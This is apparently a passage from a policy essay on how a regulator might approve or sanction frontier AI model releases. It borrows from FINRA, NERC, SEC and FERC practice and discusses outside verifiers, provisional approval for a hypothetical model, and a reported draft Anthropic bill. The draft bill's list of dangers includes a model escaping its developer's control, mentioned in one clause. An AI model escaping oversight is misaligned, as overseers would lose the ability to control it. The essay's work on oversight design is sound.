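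The procedure would need some changes. Test questions that developers have seen in advance are of little use, so the public should comment on the method while the questions stay secret. A standard should also expire unless the body shows that the tests still distinguish between models. NERC's industry ballot is the part least worth copying, because a few companies could use it to block a test they expected to fail.

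### A decision about one model

FINRA and NERC don't normally approve members' products one at a time. The SEC's review of bitcoin products is a closer comparison, because each exchange had to justify listing a particular product and the SEC had to treat similar products alike. An AI supervisor would also need to treat similar models alike, or a company could reasonably complain that an earlier, similar model was treated differently.

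For most releases, I think outside verification is the best of the four tests. The regulator should choose from an approved list and guarantee the verifier access to the model. If the developer rejects a recommendation, both sides' reasons should go to the supervisor immediately, rather than into a file that an auditor may read years later. The supervisor could then review the disputed findings de novo and leave most of the others alone.

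A model near a threshold should get only provisional approval at first. Under one possible rule, the developer could release Mythos 5.1 to vetted users for 60 days while it answered questions about the RNA test. The approval would lapse unless the supervisor renewed it, which would give the developer a reason to supply the evidence promptly. Without an expiry date, provisional approval could last as long as the Options Clearing Corporation's disputed plan, which ran for about four years without a valid finding to support it.

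Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. This would help companies plan. But if the agency missed a deadline on a possible CB-2 model, limited release should continue and general release should wait. Developers would object that a slow agency could cost them billions. Congress could reduce that cost by letting them ask a court to order a prompt decision.

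Anthropic has proposed giving the government a much heavier burden. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models, and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

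The department would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable near-term danger, either of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not on that list, although Anthropic's own CB thresholds cover them.

If the evidence about Mythos 5.1 were evenly balanced, an agency using the SEC's burden of proof would withhold approval, whereas a judge under Anthropic's draft would let the company release the model. An advantage of the draft is that a judge is harder for the president to pressure than an agency head. The draft also protects developers from officials who block models on a vague suspicion. But a judge has no team of biologists, and by the time the Commerce Department could prove a near-term risk, the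 model might already be in use.

### Punishing a developer

De novo review transfers most easily to sanctions, because many violations concern facts about the past. Suppose a developer reported that it had given a model a million tokens on a test but had given it only 100,000. A hearing panel could read the logs, and the supervisor could read them again on appeal, without either having to predict whether the model could help make a weapon.

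It is harder to decide how to treat a developer that tested carefully, answered its verifier and still misjudged a model's risk. Punishing the mistake might encourage other developers to look less closely for risks. But a supervisor that never punished wrong findings would let companies use an impressive report to avoid responsibility, which is why FERC refused to treat a verified CIP-014 assessment as full compliance. The supervisor could order the developer to withdraw or restrict the model without fining the developer, and reserve fines for concealed results, missing tests and recommendations rejected without a technical reason.
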